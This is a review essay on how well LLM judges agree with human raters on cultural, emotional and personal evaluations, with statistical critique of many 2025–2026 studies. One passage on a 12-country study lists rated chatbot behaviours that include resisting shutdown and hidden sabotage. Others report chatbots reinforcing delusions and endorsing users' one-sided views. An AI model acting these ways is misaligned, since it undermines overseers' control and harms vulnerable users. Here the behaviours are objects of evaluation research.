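If group A makes up 80% of a panel and group B the rest, a judge that matches A 90% of the time and B 30% of the time has an overall agreement of 78%, the same as a judge that matches both groups 78% of the time. If the panel were split evenly, the first judge's overall agreement would drop to 60%. The overall result may also have hidden a smaller gap between groups in the DICES-350 safety ratings, where three judges passed a replacement test with all raters but narrowly failed it with one ethnic group.

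### American and Chinese raters

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed so that American and Chinese raters would each agree among themselves but not with each other. It has 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half showing American versions of a subject and half Chinese ones. For each image, three bicultural experts wrote an evaluative question that people in the two countries might answer differently. For example, convenience-store food suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many people in China. The experts dropped a question about whether a navy suit was appropriate for a law firm, because pilot raters from both countries gave it top marks.

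Five American and five Chinese annotators answered the questions on a 1-to-5 scale. Alpha was 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese, but the two groups' averages correlated at −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on a typical image. Both groups recognized which culture an image came from, so they disagreed about its merits rather than what it showed.

On average, Americans scored the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, while Chinese annotators scored the Chinese images 0.85 points higher than the American ones. But within a single type of image, the groups' scores had a weak positive correlation of 0.04 to 0.39, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that the groups have opposite tastes. Because the experts looked for questions that would divide the groups, the results also don't show how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

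Six judges rated every image under ten different prompts. Three came from US developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese ones (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). These are the average differences in points:

| Images | Judges and Americans | Judges and Chinese annotators | Americans and Chinese annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 | 2.16 |

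Overall, the judges were closer to the Chinese annotators, mainly because of the images of Chinese food and fashion. The developer's country made little difference. On the Chinese images, models from both countries were closer to the Chinese annotators.

However, the judges hadn't learned the Chinese standard in any detail. The best weighted kappa between a judge and either group was only 0.27. The judges were simply lenient. Only 6% to 16% of each judge's scores were 1s or 2s, and on average the judges scored American images just 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones. A judge that gave everything a 4 would probably also seem to side with Americans on American images and with Chinese annotators on Chinese images, because each group scored its own culture's images higher.

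Lee and colleagues argue that leniency is only part of the explanation. When the prompt told the judges to answer as an American, five of the six still scored Chinese images closer to the Chinese average than to the American one. But this prompt only partly corrected the leniency. On the images that Americans had scored 2 or lower, the judges gave such low scores at most 27% of the time, so the leniency that remained may explain why their scores were still closer to the Chinese average.

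Adding five rated images to the prompt, one for each score from 1 to 5, made the judges slightly worse at matching the Americans' ratings of Chinese images. The result was nearly the same whether American or Chinese annotators had supplied the example ratings, which suggests that the judges learned little about either group's standard, perhaps because five examples are too few.

A smaller check with 60 real photographs gave similar but weaker results. All ten annotators were aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, so people who know only one might disagree even more.

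### Stories for five African communities

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to rate the cultural fit of AI-generated stories about their own communities, from 0 to 100. The 199 illustrated stories were about everyday life with type 2 diabetes. Five LLM judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, used the same rubric, which describes levels of cultural fit but doesn't list any community's customs.

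| Community | Raters | Reliability of their average (ICC) | Judges' correlations with that average | Judges' average score minus raters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.91 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.66 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.77 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

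None of the AmaXhosa correlations remained significant after a correction for testing 25 combinations of judge and community. With 40 stories, a correlation had to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the judges may still have done better than chance. But they did far worse than on the Luo stories. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, since a reliability of 0.77 allows a correlation of up to 0.88. However, both AmaXhosa raters were women in their late twenties, and a broader panel might have had a different standard.

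The Xichangana results are harder to interpret because the ICC for a single rater was only 0.33. The ICC was low partly because the raters disliked almost all the stories. Their scores averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of just 4.5, and such a narrow spread lowers an ICC. Correcting for the low reliability would raise the judges' correlations to about 0.48 to 0.63, close to the corrected Kikuyu values of 0.54 to 0.69.

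The raters agreed that the stories were poor, though, so disagreement among them can't explain why the judges scored the stories about 40 points higher. Language may be part of the reason. These were the only stories in Portuguese, and one participant noticed that they used the gerund as Brazilians do. Another objected to a character who wore a hat to a medical appointment, which is disrespectful in that community. A judge that hasn't learned these conventions would miss such mistakes in a fluent story with plausible local details.

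The judges' errors also hid differences between communities. GPT-5.5 gave every community's stories a mean score of 60 to 63 (calculated by adding its average error to the raters' means), while the raters' means ranged from 24.5 to 76.2. Some of that range may reflect how severely each group rated, since each group scored only its own stories. Even so, anyone who relied on GPT-5.5 would have concluded that the stories suited all five communities about equally well. In terms of measurement invariance, the judge's intercept differed between communities.

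### Chatbot behavior in 12 countries

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) studied whether people in different countries classify a chatbot's behavior differently. It covered six behaviors: resisting shutdown, reinforcing delusions, carrying out hidden sabotage when instructed to, political bias, favoring its own output and implicit stereotyping. Five crowd workers in each of 12 countries read 31 short dialogues and decided whether the chatbot showed the behavior fully, partly or not at all.

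Claude Sonnet 4.5 adapted the dialogues to each country. In one from the Philippines, the user attributes an illness to *usog*, a folk belief. The chatbot rejects this explanation and names medical causes, but helps the user record both the symptoms and a visit connected with the belief. Raters had to decide whether this help reinforced a delusion.

The dialogues tested 11 underlying questions, and the majority answer was the same in every country for only one of them. For example, raters in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines were stricter about stereotypes than raters elsewhere.

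It is hard to tell how much of this variation is cultural. Pairs of raters from the same country had an average weighted kappa of only 0.28, ranging from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France. With so little agreement, the majority view of five people can easily change by chance. Raters in different countries also saw different versions of the dialogues. The groups in *Jury Duty* had much clearer standards of their own.

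The best judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the majority labels at a weighted kappa of 0.63. A typical rater would probably do worse. If the labels behave like ordinary scores, a rater who agrees with each of the others at 0.28 would correlate with the average of four others at about 0.41. The judges matched human labels most closely where the raters agreed most with one another, as the reliability ceiling predicts.

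Ayad and colleagues also found that the judges' verdicts varied less between countries than people's did, and concluded that the judges default to a common view. This may be right, but some of the extra variation in people's verdicts is probably noise, which a good judge shouldn't reproduce.

The study used Gemini 3 Flash to judge chatbots' behavior in test conversations with and without a cultural setting. It didn't compare judges with and without cultural information. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5's political bias averaged 8.78 when the scenario named no country and 2.72 across the 12 countries. In some settings, the topics also changed from the American divide between conservatives and progressives to religion and colonial history. Without human ratings of these conversations, it's unclear how much of the difference came from Claude, the topics or the judge.

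### Good agreement on documented norms

Other studies have found that judges agree well with people on cultural material. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) used GPT-5 to evaluate ten models' explanations of what is acceptable in particular countries and communities. GPT-5's scores on 400 responses correlated with those of three trained annotators at 0.72 to 0.81. Its judgments of whether a response was correct agreed with the annotators' at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.82 among the annotators.

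*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman et al., 2026) tested whether models' advice followed norms from the Cultural Atlas, a guide to customs around the world. In Indonesia, for instance, people don't open a gift as soon as they receive it, so a good answer would tell a host to put it aside. Two judges, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, agreed with three annotators at kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. These figures come from only 105 human labels on 65 answers. The judges were stricter than the annotators, accepting about 49% of the answers compared with 59%.

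Both studies gave the judge and the annotators the same reference, such as the norm that an answer should express. An annotator could therefore check advice about Indonesian gifts without knowing anything else about Indonesia. The high agreement shows that judges can compare an answer with a written norm much as people do, but not that Indonesians would approve of the answer.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on a task that requires more local knowledge. In its requests, the user unknowingly plans to break a taboo, such as by throwing away bread in Türkiye, and this detail is hidden in a longer task. GPT-5.2 judged whether a model's answer identified the problem. It agreed with native speakers on 87.6% of 350 answers covering seven countries, with a kappa of 0.75. Only one native speaker per country checked the answers, so there is no figure for agreement between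 native speakers to compare this with.

The table compares the six studies. The figures are correlations for the stories and kappas for the rest (weighted in the fourth and sixth rows), so only large differences between figures mean much.

| Study | What the judge had to decide | Basis of people's verdicts | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and Koyejo | Is the answer about a norm correct? | A written reference | 0.79 |
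| *XL-SafetyBench* | Did the answer notice a taboo? | Native speakers' knowledge | 0.75 |
| Arif and colleagues | Does the advice follow the norm? | The written norm | 0.72 to 0.73 |
| Ayad and colleagues | Does the chatbot show a behavior? | A definition and their own view | Up to 0.63 |
| Ochieng and colleagues | How well does the story fit the community? | Their own experience | 0.26 to 0.89 |
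| Lee and colleagues | How good or appropriate is this? | Their own standards | Up to 0.27 |

### Does writing the norm down solve the problem?

One explanation is that judges do well when the rubric states the cultural norm and badly when they have to supply it themselves. The Indian-language experiment described earlier also fits, since judges did worst relative to people when assessing whether a sentence sounded natural to a native speaker. But the studies also differ in how much they depend on taste, which matters much less for deciding whether an answer mentions a taboo than for deciding whether a meal looks appealing.

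The best evidence comes from another experiment by Arif and colleagues, which varied the information but kept the questions the same. Three models chose which of two behaviors fitted a country's documented norm, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country nor norm | 70% | 78% | 76% |
| Country | 76% | 84% | 87% |
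| Country and correct norm | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Country and opposite norm | 36% | 29% | 44% |

Stating the norm helped the models choose the more appropriate behavior. This task is similar to a judge's pairwise comparison, although the models weren't scoring answers. The gain isn't surprising, because the researchers had built one of the two options from the norm. It was also smaller for Qwen, which already knew more of the norms than Llama did, so a stronger model might gain even less.

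But judges don't always fail when a norm is unwritten. The rubric for the African stories listed no customs, yet all five judges closely tracked the Luo raters and did well with the Hausa raters. The judges may have learned more about these communities, or the stories may have differed in more obvious ways. A judge can't apply a norm it hasn't learned, but the results don't show which communities' norms the judges had learned.

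Even a judge that can recognize a cultural norm may miss a violation of it. When users asked directly about a plan that would break a taboo, the ten leading models in *XL-SafetyBench* noticed the problem 83% of the time on average. When the same taboo was a minor detail in a longer request, they noticed it only 50% of the time, though the longer requests also differed in other ways. In the longer requests, they noticed legal problems 56% of the time but symbolic taboos, such as unlucky colors or numbers, only 32% of the time. The paper suggests that this is because laws are stated more explicitly in writing. These models were answering users, not judging, but a judge evaluating a whole story could overlook a custom in the same way.

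Relying on a written norm is also risky, because the norm may be wrong. When Arif and colleagues stated the opposite of the documented norm, all three models chose the documented behavior less often than chance. By contrast, the safety judges that Alloula and colleagues tested largely ignored changes to their policy. Models may accept an unfamiliar custom more readily than a new definition of safety. If so, a judge with an outdated or stereotyped norm in its rubric would probably apply it, and annotators using the same rubric might agree with every verdict.

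Even a correct norm can leave out what matters in a particular case. Vo and Koyejo examined the 78 responses on which GPT-5 and the annotators disagreed most. Of these disagreements, 38% concerned distinctions between subgroups within a culture. In another 32%, norms conflicted and GPT-5 missed which one people would implicitly put first.

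## Do judges fail on emotional and intimate matters?

"Intimate" covers at least three kinds of case, and an LLM judge might handle one and fail on another. The material may be emotional, such as a reply to someone whose father has died. The criterion may concern an unspoken inner state, such as whether that reply would make the person feel understood. Or the speaker may be vulnerable, so that a bad reply could do serious harm. Many people would expect an LLM judge to do badly on intimate matters, because it has never grieved or fallen in love and because much of what matters between two people goes unsaid.

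In most studies of emotional and intimate conversations, the raters are outsiders, trained or lay, who read the conversation afterwards. They may not know what the person in it felt.

### Twenty-one questions about empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) covers 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another tried to help. Fifty came from each of four datasets, and each dataset had its own rating framework, with 21 questions across the four. Three experts answered all the questions, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old models. Crowd workers added 2,844 ratings. The three LLMs performed similarly, so the main results use Gemini.

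The median weighted kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between crowd workers and the experts. Gemini also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with one another. Across the questions, the expert–expert and expert–LLM kappas correlated at 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the expert–expert and expert–crowd kappas.

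The 0.60 doesn't show that Gemini matched an expert, because the median of three experts is an easier target than one expert. If kappas behave roughly like correlations, a fourth expert who agreed with each of the three at r would agree with their average at:

r × √(3 / (1 + 2r))

For an r of 0.58, that is about 0.68. The last column below applies the formula to ten of the questions:

| What the raters judged | Two experts | Gemini and the experts' median | A fourth expert (estimate) |
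|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Would the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Would the person feel cared for? | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
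| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Communicating an understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Experts agreed most about visible acts, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply communicated understanding, where each rater has to decide what counts. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to unclear definitions and the guesswork of judging intentions.

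Gemini fell no further behind the experts on inferred understanding than on visible acts, contrary to the intuition about intimacy. It was roughly 0.1 below the estimate for another expert on three of the four visible acts, and above it on the last three rows of the table. With 50 conversations per question, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign of a special weakness in judging inferred understanding.

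The experts agreed fairly well on whether a reply would make someone feel understood or cared for, which also concerns an inner state. But the nine such questions in that framework overlap so much that, for eight of them, an expert's other ratings predicted more than 90% of the variance. The experts may largely have recorded one overall impression nine times, so their agreement doesn't show that they, or the judge, can distinguish feeling "seen" from feeling "accepted".

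Gemini's worst result, 0.17 on dismissing emotions, is a more serious problem, because a supporter who dismisses someone's feelings can hurt them. But its next three worst results were on whether a reply was relevant (0.23), whether it was fluent (0.27), and a single broad question about empathy (0.35). Relevance and fluency have little to do with emotion, so emotional content alone doesn't explain where this judge failed.

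Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Four crowd workers put it in four different categories, one of which was validating emotions. Even after an hour of training, the workers for one of the datasets agreed less with the experts than the experts did with one another.

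### Stated and implied feelings

A judge may do better when people put their feelings into words. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people labelled each comment with one or more of 28 categories. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models then labelled each comment 40 times.

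The models agreed with people's labels most on gratitude (correlations of 0.63 to 0.76) and love (0.51 to 0.66). They did much worse on approval (0.10 to 0.15) and realization (0.06 to 0.18). Love is surely more intimate than approval, but people often use the word "love" when they express it. Inoshita and colleagues scored each emotion on how closely its name matched the comments and how many comments contained a word associated with it. Models and people tended to agree more on emotions with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.51).

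Knowing the most likely label is also different from knowing how people's answers vary. To compare the two sets of answers, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2

Here p is the distribution of people's labels, q is the model's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If everyone says "amusement" and the model splits evenly between "amusement" and "annoyance", the JSD is 0.31.

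The models' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.59. A much smaller model trained on the same dataset reached 0.30. The LLMs' answers varied only slightly more on comments where people's answers varied more, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the trained model.

The study's title overstates how well LLMs capture the labels themselves. Even when everyone had chosen the same emotion, the LLMs' average divergence was 0.31 to 0.56, so they must often have added other labels or missed the right one. On the other comments, three to five answers give only a rough estimate of how opinion splits, so even a perfect model would have a divergence above zero. The method may also have hurt the LLMs' results, since in the earlier work on annotator disagreement, asking a model directly for the percentages worked better than counting its repeated answers.

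### Scores for empathy and safety

For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) had three experts with psychiatric training rate replies to 1,000 mental health conversations on seven attributes. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same replies from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the scores for each model that had written replies and compared the judges' averages with the experts'. These are the ranges across the four judges:

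| Attribute | Same ranking of models (ICC) | Same scores (ICC) | Judges' average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
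| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

Badawi and colleagues conclude that the judges are unreliable on safety and relevance, and suggest that they lack the necessary expertise. At least for safety, a simpler explanation is that the models barely differed. The experts found almost all the replies safe, and the models' average safety scores ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. With differences this small, small errors are enough to change the models' ranking. The low ICCs therefore don't show that the judges can't recognize unsafe replies, and testing that would require a set with many more of them.

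The judges ranked the models almost as well on empathy as on guidance, but their empathy scores were far too high. Correcting for leniency could fix much of that inflation. But a judge that ranks models well over 1,000 conversations may still be wrong about which of two replies is more empathetic. The ranking is also uncertain because it covers only nine models. For GPT-4o, the 95% interval for the ICC on empathy ran from 0.33 to 0.89.

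A study of single dialogues found no weakness on empathy either. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who became increasingly hostile while justifying bad behavior. GPT-4o and three trained annotators rated the chatbots' side of 70 dialogues. GPT-4o's scores correlated most strongly with the annotators' average on empathy, the most emotional criterion (0.65), followed by respectful tone (0.54), specificity (0.38) and ethical guidance (0.34). The reliability of the annotators' average was nearly the same for all four criteria (0.68 to 0.72), so noise in the human ratings can't explain the lower correlation on ethics, although Deng and colleagues attribute it partly to lower human agreement.

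Judges may also be lenient because they apply a criterion differently than people do. *PsychoSafe* (2026) evaluates refusals that are meant to draw on psychology. LLM judges agreed well with people on whether a reply refused and whether it pointed to outside help, but less well on whether it was psychologically grounded. On that criterion, the selected judge scored replies 0.56 points higher than one annotator and 0.94 higher than the other. The paper suggests that the annotators compared each reply with psychological theory in general, while the judge scored it on what was reasonable given the little the user had said.

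### When the user is at risk

If a speaker's vulnerability made judges fail, conversations about suicide should be among the hardest to judge. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an LLM plays users with different levels of suicide risk. A judge checks whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, stayed supportive and kept within its limits as an AI.

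The judge answers up to 35 questions one at a time, most of them yes/no, rather than giving an overall impression. In each area, the questions start with the most serious failures. A "yes" means the chatbot did something harmful or left out something important, and it settles the rating for that area. The chatbot gets the top rating only if the judge finds none of the listed failures.

With this rubric, chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among clinicians, at least 0.77 between LLM judges and clinicians, and 0.78 among LLM judges. An earlier version gave the judge the whole rubric at once. Belli and colleagues found that splitting it into separate questions made ratings more consistent among clinicians and between clinicians and judges. However, the clinicians had calibrated their ratings beforehand, and simulated users may express distress more plainly than real ones do.

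Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations...*, studied replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. They turned 16 clinical case descriptions into messages and collected replies from four chatbots. In one message, the user believed that hostile forces wanted to take away his magical powers. Llama 3.1 405B advised him to create a "physical or metaphysical" protective barrier.

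The researchers developed seven yes/no questions with clinicians, and two people answered them for each reply. The two agreed at a kappa of 0.80 and then resolved their differences. Kappa with their final answers was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model, 0.56 for Kimi K2 and 0.74 for a majority vote of the three.

Agreement depended heavily on the question. The majority vote agreed with people at 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but at only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. The users were equally vulnerable in both cases, so vulnerability can't explain the difference. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is more abstract and harder to define. The overall kappa of 0.80 doesn't show whether the two people also struggled to judge embellishment, and neither had clinical training.

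Narrow questions also worked well in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable dynamics. Raters decided whether a reply committed one particular violation. The judge agreed with individual annotators at a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.76 between pairs of annotators.

### Comforting a user or taking their side

A supportive reply can comfort someone without accepting their version of events. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell comfort from acceptance. GPT-5.6 Luna answered Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 then rated how far each answer soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame.

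Two raters from a professional counseling program scored 60 of the answers. The estimates for a third expert use the same reasoning as before, but with two experts in the average:

| Behavior | Two experts | Judges and the experts' average | A third expert (estimate) | Lay average and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.67 and 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.71 and 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
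| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.63 and 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Soothing best fits the intuition that judges fail on intimate matters, because the judges did worse on it than another expert probably would have. But they seem to have done better than another expert on endorsement, which requires working out whose side a warm reply takes. Both differences are uncertain, because the 95% interval for the experts' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64, and the researchers chose answers that covered a wide range of endorsement, which tends to raise agreement.

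Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had identified. Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot, but much of it could be noise. Agreement between two lay raters on endorsement was only 0.08, so the average of three has a reliability of about 0.21. The experts' ratings are noisy too, so even if lay people's shared opinion matched the experts' exactly, the expected correlation between their ratings would be only about 0.34. The actual correlation was 0.41. Lay people's shared opinion may therefore be close to the experts', but three raters are too few to show it.

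What raters are asked matters more here than who they are. Lay people found friend-style and therapist-style answers about equally helpful, although the friend-style answers endorsed more. Validating a judge only against helpfulness ratings could therefore show good agreement without showing whether the judge detects endorsement.

### Couples, families and sex

Few studies compare LLM judges with people on romantic or family matters. The closest is *RESCUE-BENCH* by Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), which uses 191 clips from documentary series about couple and family therapy. It tests whether models can interpret the conversations, not whether they can rate replies, but a judge would need to interpret such conversations too.

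Ten models averaged 4.05 out of 5 on describing what a speaker felt and 3.58 on describing what the speaker thought of another person. They identified the pattern of the relationship, such as one partner pursuing while the other withdraws, in only 40% of cases. Hu and colleagues explain that partners often express their attitudes indirectly, through the therapist, and that hurt may appear as anger.

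These results suggest that relationships are harder to read than individual feelings. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the labels and three annotators then checked them against the videos, so the labels may partly reflect one model's interpretation. It's also hard to tell how poor 40% is without a score for people on the same task. Couples had six possible patterns and families had eight, and several could occur in the same scene.

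There is even less evidence on sexual matters. The safety tests by Alloula and colleagues included requests that mentioned sex, but the judges only had to decide whether a policy allowed those requests. The tests don't show whether a judge can tell good sexual advice from bad.

### Is intimacy itself the problem?

On the available evidence, how clearly a criterion is defined predicts agreement much better than how intimate the subject is. The strongest support comes from studies in which agreement varied widely between questions about the same conversations. Contreras found a similar pattern in ordinary chatbot replies, so it isn't specific to emotion. In the 2024 comparison with specialists, LLM judges agreed with clinical psychologists nearly as often as with dietitians.

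But a criterion that people agree on can still be unclear to a judge. Raters agreed almost perfectly on the Loneliness posts, yet every judge failed on them. Gemini's failure on the criterion of dismissing emotions is also much larger than the experts' disagreement can explain.

Intimacy may still cause failures indirectly, by making good criteria harder to write. It is easy to specify what counts as suggesting professional help, but much harder to specify what counts as finding the right words for a particular person. If a rubric includes only the first criterion, LLM judges will agree well with humans partly because neither has to assess the wording.

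No study here varied intimacy separately from the clarity of the criterion. A study could do this by applying a clear criterion and a vague one to replies about a bereavement and replies about a broken laptop. If intimacy itself is a problem, judges should trail a held-out person by more on the bereavement replies than on the laptop replies, under both criteria. If only clarity matters, the gap should be about the same for both subjects.

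## Can a judge tell what one particular person wants?

Most of the human ratings discussed so far came from outsiders, who judged texts meant for someone else. First-person ratings may be harder to predict, because the user knows things the transcript doesn't show. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a bread recipe without mentioning that guests are coming in three hours, and it gives a good recipe whose dough has to rise overnight. An outside rater might call the answer excellent, but the person who asked finds it useless.

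An LLM judge would miss this, but so would any human outsider. One can think of a user's rating as having three unrelated parts:

user's rating = what the material shows + what only the user knows + error

If the first part accounts for a share v of the variance, no outsider's ratings can correlate with the user's at more than √v. For example, if v is 0.4, the maximum correlation is 0.63.

A judge's correlation of 0.30 with users is hard to interpret on its own. If an outside person who sees the same material also gets 0.30, the judge may lack the information it needs. If that person gets 0.60, the judge is missing something that outsiders can see. A fair test therefore needs the outside person's score as a baseline.

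Studies of first-person ratings usually compare the judge with a simple rule, if they make any comparison at all. Private information may be one reason single votes in Chatbot Arena are hard to predict, since visitors vote on answers to their own questions.

### A research assistant and its users

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that answers researchers' questions with a report on the literature. It infers a profile of the user from papers they choose, proposes ways to tailor the report, and then writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer science researchers tried the tool with five papers and three questions of their own. They made 1,044 judgments of its profiles, proposals and reports, and were satisfied 73% of the time.

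The researchers then tested whether four LLM judges could have predicted the complaints. For each output that a user disliked, they added two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one in the most similar style. The judges saw what the user had seen, including the papers, the chosen actions and the highlighted passages in the report. They also got six examples and a definition of the possible flaw. Always guessing "satisfied" would have been right two-thirds of the time, and no judge did significantly better. Using fewer examples or asking directly about satisfaction didn't help.

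This is a poor result, but the judges may still have been better than chance at telling disliked outputs from liked ones. A judge that flagged 60% of the disliked outputs and 30% of the liked ones would also be right two-thirds of the time, yet its kappa would be 0.29. The tests may also have been too small to detect a modest advantage. If the roughly 280 disliked outputs were spread evenly over the nine most common complaints, each test would cover about 90 outputs. A judge would then need to be right about 75% of the time to beat the fixed guess significantly, even before correcting for multiple tests.

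Another researcher given the same papers could probably have noticed some of the flaws, such as a profile that used the wrong technical terms for the user's field. Other reasons for rejecting an output were private. One participant, for example, avoided complex actions until the tool seemed to understand the basics. The study compared the judges only with a fixed guess, so it can't show how much of their failure came from private reasons.

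Gemini 2.5 Flash, the LLM judge that Balepur and colleagues used to develop the tool, did much better on questions that an outsider can check. It agreed with one of the researchers 88% of the time on whether a statement in a profile contradicted the cited papers, and 86% of the time on whether a report had carried out an action. The team measured this agreement after revising the prompts to improve it. The tool scored well on measures like these, but none of them covered the nine complaints.

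### Conversations rated by the people in them

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) used recordings of strangers who had talked for at least 25 minutes and then filled in a survey about the conversation. The survey answers gave each of 1,636 conversations a success score from 0 to 1. Four open models with at most 30 billion parameters rated the conversations from audio or transcripts. Even with the best of several prompts, the highest correlation between a model's ratings and the participants' scores was only 0.32.

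The judges could recognize extreme cases. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B correctly ordered 94% of the pairs that matched one of the 91 most successful conversations with one of the 35 least successful, while picking the longer transcript was right for 83%. On 1,000 more typical pairs, whose success scores differed by more than 0.1, the judge was not much better than the length rule at telling which conversation had gone better for the people in it. The judge got 66% right and the length rule got 61%.

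The same judges also did badly when the human raters were outsiders to the conversation. In a second dataset, separate raters compared calls in which someone booked or changed a flight with the help of an AI system or a human agent. A held-out rater agreed with the others 84% of the time on which agent had handled the task better, while the best judge agreed 65% of the time, the same as always picking the shorter call. On which agent sounded more human, the held-out rater agreed 87% of the time and the best judge 67%. The outsiders could hear differences that these judges missed, so the judges may have missed audible clues in the strangers' conversations too, in addition to private feelings such as boredom that a polite stranger can hide.

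Züfle and colleagues also propose using 32 of the rated conversations to put every judge's scores on a common scale. Like other corrections of scale, this makes judges easier to compare but doesn't improve their correlation with people's ratings.

### Votes on one's own data

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where users submit a dataset and a question, then choose between analyses by two unnamed models. The site collected 2,038 votes from 779 users. Three recent judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, evaluated 500 of the pairs and matched the user's vote on 66% to 67% of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

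The judges' rankings of the 12 competing models correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64. Noise in the votes partly explains these low correlations, since each model appeared in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons on average.

Much of the disagreement was over visible features of the reports. When one report had more figures than the other, users chose it 69.7% of the time, while the judges chose it 56.7% of the time on average. On those pairs, counting figures would have predicted the user's vote about as well as the judges did across all 500 pairs. The judges were more likely than users to choose analyses that used more tools, and they often cited validation and statistical support as reasons. Users and judges therefore seem to weigh the same attributes differently, as people with different preferences do, although users' private needs may add to the gap.

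A judge may not need to copy the users here. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the report they considered more correct 68% to 78% of the time, while users chose it 41% of the time. The judges may have been wrong about which report was correct, but users may not have been able to check the statistics either. A user's vote is the best evidence of what that user prefers, but much weaker evidence of which analysis is right. Training a judge on such votes could make it agree with users more often but make it worse at penalizing errors.

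### Personalization studied without the users

Researchers who study personalization often don't ask the person concerned. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on the subject from a leading 2025 conference. LLM judges appeared in 17 of them, but only two studied real users of the system.

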